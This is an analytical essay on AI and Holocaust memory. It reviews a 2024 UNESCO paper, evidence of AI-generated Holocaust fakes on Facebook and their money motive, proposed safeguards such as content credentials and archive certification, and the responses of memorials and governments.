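1. AI can produce forgeries that most people cannot tell from real recordings.
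2. The public learns that such forgeries exist.
3. A denier faced with a real recording, such as a survivor's testimony, says that AI made it.
4. Listeners cannot easily check, so they give the recording less weight than they would have done before.

The first two steps are hardly in doubt, and the third takes a denier no effort, so the argument depends on the fourth. A photograph supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two likelihoods was high when convincing fakes were hard to make. As they become easier to make, the ratio falls towards one, and at one even a real photograph no longer supports the claim.

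Deniers can dismiss a single picture as AI-generated much more easily than the historical record as a whole. To dismiss the whole record, they would have to explain away Nazi documents, the sites themselves, confessions and thousands of testimonies, and much of this evidence is too old for AI to have made. In Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook*, Mareike Kelzenberg, a historian at the Sandbostel memorial, uses dates in a similar way to rule out AI slop for images posted before 2023. An archive can prove when it received a tape of a survivor, but someone who comes across a cropped photograph on Facebook usually has no date to go by. The deniers' argument is therefore strongest against loose images on social media and weaker against the archives that worry Makhortykh.

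According to the argument, deniers will call real evidence AI-made and audiences will believe them. Memorials and other educational institutions made a claim close to the second prediction in KZ-Gedenkstätte Dachau's *Open letter* (2026), writing that users "increasingly doubt even authentic historical documents". They are well placed to notice such a change, but their statement is not a measurement. An experiment could measure the change, for example by showing the same archive photographs to people who had recently seen fakes and to people who had not, and comparing how many in each group believed the photographs were authentic. It would also have to test whether a denier's accusation adds to the doubt, since general wariness of images does not by itself show that liars benefit.

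### Invented prisoners on Facebook

The 2024 paper contained no examples of forged evidence, but some appeared within a year. One viral image shows a curly-haired girl on a tricycle, supposedly Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died at Auschwitz. There is no record that she existed. Another shows "Hank", an invented Czech violinist at Auschwitz. In Daily Tribune's *AI slop presents revisionist Holocaust take* (2026), Iris Groschek, a historian at Hamburg's memorials, dated the first examples to spring 2025 and said that some sites were publishing such content once a minute. Digital Journal noted that Facebook still carried some of these fakes on 26 January 2026, the day before the annual commemoration of the victims.

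Other posts misuse real people. Summers showed the posts to survivors and their families for *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* (August 2026), an article for AAP FactCheck, an Australian news agency's fact-checking service. One post showed Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician, as a boy he did not recognise, without the glasses he wore at that age. It also said he was born in Czechoslovakia in 1936 and deported to Auschwitz. All of this was wrong. "It is made up, but not totally," Kraus said. The Nazis had put his family on a train to Auschwitz, but it changed course after a bridge was bombed.

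The mistake resembles Bard's account of Liubar, in which a famous story replaced an obscure one. Nobody knows whether a model or the person posting made this mistake. Summers found similar fakes of Olga Horak, Regina Zielinski and Eddie Jaku, who have died and cannot correct them.

The most systematic description comes from the memorial at Neuengamme, a former concentration camp in Hamburg. Possin (2026), in *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* ("AI slop writes history"), analysed 50 images and 50 videos that 60 Facebook accounts had posted between 1 June and 7 August 2026. He first took every recent AI post he found by searching for Neuengamme. He then added posts from general searches for concentration camps and posts that Facebook suggested, while avoiding too many from any one account. Because the sample is not random, the percentages describe these 100 posts rather than Facebook as a whole.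 He sorted the posts by what they show, and one post could fall into several categories.

| What the post shows | Share of the 100 posts |
|---|---|
| Solidarity among prisoners | 33% |
| Portrait of a single prisoner | 30% |
| Grateful freed prisoners | 28% |
| Child or teenage prisoners | 24% |
| Prisoners as a faceless mass | 19% |
| The liberators' point of view | 19% |
| Perpetrators | 18% |
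| Forced labour | 10% |
| Acts of remembrance | 5% |

Prisoners in striped clothing appear in 81 of the posts, but dead or badly injured prisoners appear in only 11. Possin concludes that the slop romanticises the Holocaust more than it plays it down, with stories of shared bread and heroic rescue. The posts can also be factually wrong. Fifteen are set in Neuengamme, and at least three of these show grateful freed prisoners. British troops found the main camp empty when they reached it in May 1945, because the SS had already removed the prisoners. The three scenes therefore show something that never happened, unless they are set at a subcamp or on a march.

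Meta, which owns Facebook, had labelled 26 of the 50 images as AI-generated but only 8 of the videos. About 40 of the 100 posts had no indication of AI, even counting warnings from other users in the comments. Such warnings appeared under one post in five, so some viewers do spot the fakes. Possin did not examine whether these viewers also distrust real photographs.

Each post drew few reactions. The median was 115 likes and 4 comments, and the most popular post had 2,307 likes, while the World Jewish Congress's video of Anne Frank attracted about 16,000 reactions. Possin argues that the danger lies in the number of posts rather than the reach of each. This is plausible and consistent with Groschek's impression, but the total number of posts can't be estimated from a sample of 100 chosen ones. Possin also suspects that some accounts are bots reacting to one another, which would make the human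 audience even smaller.

### Money and hatred

The motive for much of this seems to be money. eWeek's *AI-Generated Holocaust Images Flood Social Media, Causing Pain and Distorting History* describes a BBC investigation that traced many of the posts to people in Pakistan and elsewhere who earn money from Facebook traffic. One of them, Fazal Rahman, said that pages with hundreds of thousands of followers could make up to $1,000 a month, and that views from Western countries paid far more than views from Asia. According to Meta's data, most of the pages that Summers examined were also based in Pakistan. Possin did not test motives, but 99 of his 100 posts were aimed at English speakers, and 24 had signs of copying, such as captions that break off in mid-sentence. Amateur Photographer found that a page called Whispers of History, which promises "true, human stories", had used two earlier names,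 the first of which was Indah Setiani.

Most of these accounts cannot be earning much, because their median following in the Neuengamme sample was about 8,400, far below the level Rahman described. One person may run many pages, however. Keck thinks some slop also comes from people who want to encourage denial, but she gives no example.

Makhortykh's forecast was therefore partly right. He expected fabricated images, and he saw that platforms funded by advertising reward whatever holds people's attention. But he thought of this as something that helps antisemitic trolls, and otherwise worried about models making mistakes. He did not foresee that people with no evident interest in denial would forge evidence of the Holocaust in bulk. Many of their posts use the language of remembrance. Of the 42 posts in the Neuengamme sample that had hashtags, 27 used #neverforget. Deniers could still exploit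 these posts, because each exposed fake makes it easier to dismiss real photographs as fake.

Hostile users are also still active. CyberWell, an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, collected 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026 that it had confirmed as antisemitic. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* classes 21.5 per cent of them, or about 66 posts, as Holocaust-related hate speech, which often mocked the genocide instead of denying it. Because CyberWell collected only antisemitic posts, its data cannot show what share of AI content about the Holocaust is hateful. But the whole collection had more than 30 million views, an average of nearly 100,000 per post. A few very popular videos may have raised the average a lot, and views are not comparable with likes. Still, the figure suggests that hateful clips can reach far more people than a typical sentimental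 fake on Facebook. The platforms eventually removed 63.5 per cent of the posts, though some that glorified or incited violence had millions of views by then.

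## The recommendations and how they were received

Makhortykh ends the 2024 paper with advice to governments, education ministries, archives, AI companies and researchers, and includes separate advice for teachers in an earlier chapter. He bases the advice on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a general, non-binding text that member states adopted in November 2021. Its principles include fairness, transparency, accountability and respect for human rights, and Makhortykh tries to explain how they apply to the history of the Holocaust.

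The practical link between the two texts is the Ethical Impact Assessment, a method UNESCO published in 2023 for examining the risks of an AI system. Makhortykh wants companies to use it when they design systems, and public authorities to use it when they buy AI tools for schools. He admits that its criteria may need adapting. He leaves open whether fairness requires more than giving every user the same access to information about the Holocaust, and whether companies have an ethical duty to protect the record of a genocide. Much of his advice to companies makes sense only if they have that duty.

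### What AI companies should do

Makhortykh asks companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means working out whom a system could harm and how to prevent that harm. They should disclose how they moderate content and which sources about the Holocaust they used in development. They should also keep reviewing their training data and draw it from many countries and languages to reduce data voids.

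He wants survivors, their descendants, Jewish communities and historians to take part in design, for example through focus groups and user tests. He says this would reduce the risk of denial and distortion but offers no evidence. Their involvement would probably have helped with the Historical Figures app, since any historian who tried it would have noticed that its Goebbels character denied his part in the genocide. It would help less with a chatbot's errors about Liubar, because no panel of advisers can check what a model will say about every small town.

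Users should also have a way to complain and get redress. This works well for a search result or a public post, which other people can see and report. But a chatbot's answer is usually private and may be different the next time someone asks, and a pupil who doesn't notice that a witness is invented won't know to complain.

The most technical request is for content credentials in AI-generated media. They work roughly like this:

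1. The software that makes an image attaches a record of which tool made it.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image.
3. It signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key that only the company holds.
4. Anyone can then use the company's matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

A credential is good evidence, but a missing one shows very little. A screenshot doesn't keep the attached data, and someone who wants to deceive can use a free tool that never attaches any. Old recordings have no credentials either. If viewers come to expect credentials, a genuine 1980s tape of a survivor could look suspicious, which would help deniers call it fake.

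Makhortykh seems aware of this. He mentions the Starling Lab at Stanford University, which develops ways to capture, store and verify digital content, and suggests that historians and survivors join efforts to certify real material. But his formal recommendation to companies covers only AI-generated media.

### What teachers should do

The advice to teachers is more concrete. They should teach the history first, including the history of antisemitism, and explain how an AI tool works before pupils use it. They should use "extreme caution" when creating lesson materials with generative AI, and get guidance and materials from reliable organisations. Makhortykh also says that traditional methods may sometimes suit the subject better, and that there is little evidence that virtual or augmented reality improves learning.

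He rules out virtual reality that simulates a concentration camp, and quotes IHRA's 2019 teaching guidelines in support. The guidelines warn that role play can trivialise the genocide or distress pupils with traumatic histories, and that some pupils become excited by the power and "glamour" of the Nazis.

To teach AI literacy, Makhortykh suggests that pupils ask a system about a well-known episode, or about the life of a victim, and look for what it simplifies or gets wrong. The idea is sensible, but a well-known episode is a poor choice. The chatbots in the 2023 audit were usually right about Babyn Yar and did worse on obscure massacres, so a class that tests only famous events may conclude that chatbots are reliable. A local event would be a better test if the teacher has a good source to check the answers against.

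He also suggests that pupils might use AI to visualise part of a survivor's testimony while reflecting critically on the technology's limits. This is close to what he criticises in the Ashkelon exhibition. A teacher can explain in class what the picture is, but pupils can post it online without that explanation.

### Recorded survivors and searchable archives

Makhortykh prefers educational tools in which AI selects material instead of writing it. In Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, a visitor asks a question aloud and the program picks the most suitable reply from a survivor's recorded answers. "Tell Me, Inge", launched in 2023, does the same with answers from the survivor Inge Auerbacher and adds 3D animations. Auerbacher, her relatives and oral historians worked on it with the developers.

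This design removes the danger of invented testimony, because the survivor said every word of each answer, even if the program picks the wrong answer for a question. A language model wrote the lines for the simulated Goebbels in the Historical Figures app, so those could be invented. In the white paper by Lee and colleagues, Presner's team add that people did much of the work on Dimensions in Testimony, from planning the questions to training the program that selects the replies.

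Makhortykh is less careful about the distinction when he lists AI-generated videos of Warsaw Ghetto Uprising fighters, made by the Israeli company D-ID and the March of the Living, as a similar project. A generated video shows a face moving in ways no camera recorded, even if the words are authentic. He was also in a difficult position when judging "Tell Me, Inge", because Meta and StoryFile made it in partnership with UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, which commissioned his paper.

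The case for AI in archives is stronger. The Arolsen Archives in Germany hold information on about 17.5 million people, and have used AI to index prisoner and transfer lists that are slow to process by hand. Hatfield (2024), in *Unesco warns that AI could rewrite Holocaust history* in The Art Newspaper, reported that AI also helps the archive answer 20,000 queries a year. Yad Vashem, the remembrance centre in Jerusalem, uses it to identify previously unknown victims. An archivist can check a name that a program has extracted against the original document, so a mistake is much easier to catch than one in a chatbot's account of a massacre.

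### No threshold and no deadline

Makhortykh does not say how accurate an AI system should be, when it should reach that accuracy, or who should check. He acknowledges that he sets no level of accuracy and explains that the industry has no established standards for handling such information. He therefore asks researchers to develop standards, companies to accept performance measures that several interested groups have agreed on, and governments to monitor whether their own policies work.

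A percentage would have meant little without a fixed set of questions, because chatbot audits have produced very different scores depending on what the researchers asked. But Makhortykh could have named a set of questions, or proposed that companies publish their results on one every year. Without a step like these, a company can say it follows the advice no matter what its chatbot says about Babyn Yar.

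*AI and the Holocaust* asks governments to regulate AI platforms while protecting freedom of expression, set up national commissions on AI ethics and share information with one another. It asks education ministries to put AI literacy into the curriculum, including computer science lessons. Its advice on buying software comes closest to enforcement, because a school authority can refuse tools that lack an impact assessment without needing a new law or inspector.

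He is also undecided about how much a standard should cover. Starting from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, he first suggests that standards should only stop AI from generating or amplifying antisemitic and denialist claims. He then says that this may not be enough, because developers still have to choose which lawful material to put first. The second view is better, because a standard limited to denial would have allowed most of the errors in the audits, including the invented witnesses.

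The choice of lawful material also involves a trade-off between safe answers, drawn from a few trusted sources, and broader ones. Makhortykh argues that AI should recognise diverse narratives about the Holocaust "without accommodating denial or misinformation", and that developers should train it on a wider range of sources. Wider training data will not help much if developers then limit answers to what is in a handful of encyclopedias. One possible compromise is to vary the filter by question, requiring an authoritative source when a user asks whether the gas chambers existed but allowing material from specialist archives when a user asks about a village in Ukraine.

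Archives can supply more of that material, and he urges them to keep digitising their collections, partly so that companies can train AI on them. But the perpetrators took many of the photographs, without the consent of the people in them. Survivors who recorded testimony often agreed to specific uses, before anyone could have asked them about AI. A model trained on such material might reproduce images of corpses or turn a victim's face into a commercial product.

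Makhortykh proposes that developers build consent rules into training, and that archives write guidelines on what AI systems may use. These measures are reasonable for collections that an archive hands over under contract, but they give little protection to material already on an open website, where a company can copy it without asking. Digitisation also fills a data void only where documents exist, and in some small towns the killers left few witnesses to write any.

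### How the press and institutions responded

The Associated Press (AP) put deepfakes among the biggest concerns in a story ABC News ran as *AI could help spread false information on Holocaust, UNESCO report warns*. Makhortykh does not rank his concerns this way, and he had no example of forged Holocaust evidence. The AP mentioned hallucinations and narrow sources further down, but its readers probably came away thinking mainly of forgers, while the paper's measurements came from asking popular products ordinary questions.

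Agence France-Presse (AFP), in a report the Mail & Guardian published as *UNESCO warns that AI technology risks spreading Holocaust denial and anti-Semitism* (2024), gave more space to chatbots that invent history. It also interviewed Karel Fracapane, one of the two UNESCO officials who supervised the paper. He said that, given the state of the technology at the time, he leaned towards seeing AI as more of a menace than an opportunity. He also linked the spread of hate speech online to the rise of far-right politicians in Western Europe, which Makhortykh does not try to do.

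AFP added a case that Makhortykh had left out. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of ethnically diverse Nazi soldiers, apparently because of an attempt to make the model more inclusive. The case is awkward for his advice, which lists fairness and diversity among the principles developers should follow but does not discuss what they should do when diversity and accuracy conflict.

Jewish and remembrance organisations helped to spread the news. IHRA and CRIF, the council that represents Jewish institutions in France, both reprinted UNESCO's announcement. CRIF's version, *New UNESCO report warns generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*, repeated the claim that 80 per cent of young people use AI several times a day. Both organisations lent the warning their authority, but neither text is an independent assessment of it.

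Hatfield asked what museums and archives could do about the threat. She describes how several of them use AI but quotes none of them on the paper. Her conclusion is bleaker than Makhortykh's. Until companies and policymakers adopt standards, she writes, it falls to teachers and individuals, including schoolchildren, to judge what is genuine. She also cites a 2023 study by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, which found that 84 per cent of Americans were concerned that people would use generative AI to spread false or misleading information.

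### Forty years of alarm

In the white paper that Lee and colleagues published in March 2026, Robert Ehrenreich of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Michael Haley Goldman of New Hampshire Humanities, writing in a personal capacity, place such warnings in a longer history. They recall that specialists have predicted dire effects from new media for over 40 years. Specialists worried about Holocaust literature in the 1980s, then about popular films, and later about Dimensions in Testimony, which Makhortykh now recommends as a good example.

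Ehrenreich and Haley Goldman do not treat this as a reason to discount the latest alarm. They say specialists never managed to slow a new medium down, but did reduce some of the worst problems through teaching, reliable resources and work with internet companies. Their main example is the museum's effort against denial sites in search results, which had support from a Google grant programme.

They also think generative AI differs from the earlier media because people decide to watch a film, whereas AI answers increasingly reach them in the course of daily life. Almost 80 per cent of arts and cultural organisations had fewer visits from traditional searches in the first half of 2025, according to a report they cite. Over roughly the same period, visits to the museum's online encyclopedia from ChatGPT links rose sharply. The museum cannot tell how many other people saw such a link but did not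 click because the summary satisfied them.

It is unclear whether the earlier remedy would work again. A museum could once push its own page above a denier's, so users would read what the museum had written. A chatbot may draw on the same page and still rewrite it badly. Ehrenreich and Haley Goldman therefore propose test sites in secondary schools and universities around the world, where teachers would try different ways of using AI and researchers would compare the results. Makhortykh's advice to teachers would be a good candidate for testing, since he gives no evidence that pupils who follow it become better at spotting errors.

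Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, another contributor to the white paper, argues in the University of Sussex's *AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education* that institutions should first decide what they want Holocaust memory and education to achieve, instead of asking what AI is good for. Makhortykh similarly tells teachers to choose tools that serve their learning objectives. He is less cautious in his advice to museums, recommending that they adopt AI to open up their collections.

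### Open letter, funding and UN statement

In August 2026 Makhortykh was still urging others to turn attention into action, through better safeguards, new regulation or new ways of teaching. By then memorials had made demands of their own. Eight former concentration camps, the Arolsen Archives, the Jewish Museum Berlin and many other institutions signed an open letter to social media platforms on 13 January 2026, which Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives in full. It contains no reference to the UNESCO paper. The signatories want platforms to:

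1. look for AI content that distorts history, without waiting for users to report it;
2. let users report such content as misinformation;
3. stop accounts that spread it from earning money;
4. label all AI-generated content, and remove posts that break this rule;
5. work with memorials, archives and experts on better detection.

These demands are narrower than Makhortykh's recommendations and easier to check. The third is the most promising because it removes the main motive for the slop. The fourth depends on detection, since a platform can remove an unlabelled fake only if it recognises it. The signatories don't define content that distorts history, and a strict moderator might well include the World Jewish Congress's own AI video of Anne Frank.

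Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, supported clear labels and, where necessary, removal, according to The Star's *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery* (2026). Platforms were far from meeting the fourth demand that summer. Meta had labelled only about a third of the Facebook posts in Possin's sample. It is unclear whether this was an improvement, because there is no comparable count from before the letter.

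In October the German government and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, announced funding for certifying real documents instead of labelling fakes. The Global Authentic Memory Initiative (GAMI), a non-profit, gets 100,000 euros from the government and 300,000 from Google.org. Three Munich students founded GAMI in November 2025, according to LMU's *Fighting Deepfakes*. Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen* (2026) names the memorials' letter as the background to the funding and does not mention UNESCO.

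Hesse (2026), in *Google.org und Bundesregierung fördern Schutz vor KI-Fälschungen*, describes how an archive calculates a fingerprint of each digitised file, adds a timestamp and signs the result. Anyone who later doubts the file can compare it with the deposited proof instead of guessing from the picture whether AI made it. GAMI has run pilot projects with the memorials at Dachau and Flossenbürg.

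The proof shows that a file has not changed since the archive registered it, but not that the original was genuine. Good image generators existed before 2026, so for now a sceptic shown a timestamp from that year must still trust the archive about where the document was before. The method will be more useful against future accusations, such as a denier's claim that someone forged a photograph in 2035. It is less useful on Facebook, because cropping or compressing a picture changes an exact fingerprint.

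That autumn, 52 states issued a joint statement on the subject at the UN Human Rights Council. According to the World Jewish Congress's press release, published in San Diego Jewish World as *52 U.N. members call for strong measures* (2026), Austria, Czechia and Slovakia led the initiative, which the Congress has helped to organise for years. The states warned that AI can spread Holocaust denial and distortion at unprecedented speed, and called for stronger safeguards, transparency, due diligence, human oversight and accountability.

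Most of these words also appear in Makhortykh's recommendations, but they are common in AI policy, and the press release does not mention his paper. The three countries have organised a statement on antisemitism, with its own theme, every year since 2020. The 2025 statement also had 52 supporters, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so choosing AI as the theme did not increase the total.
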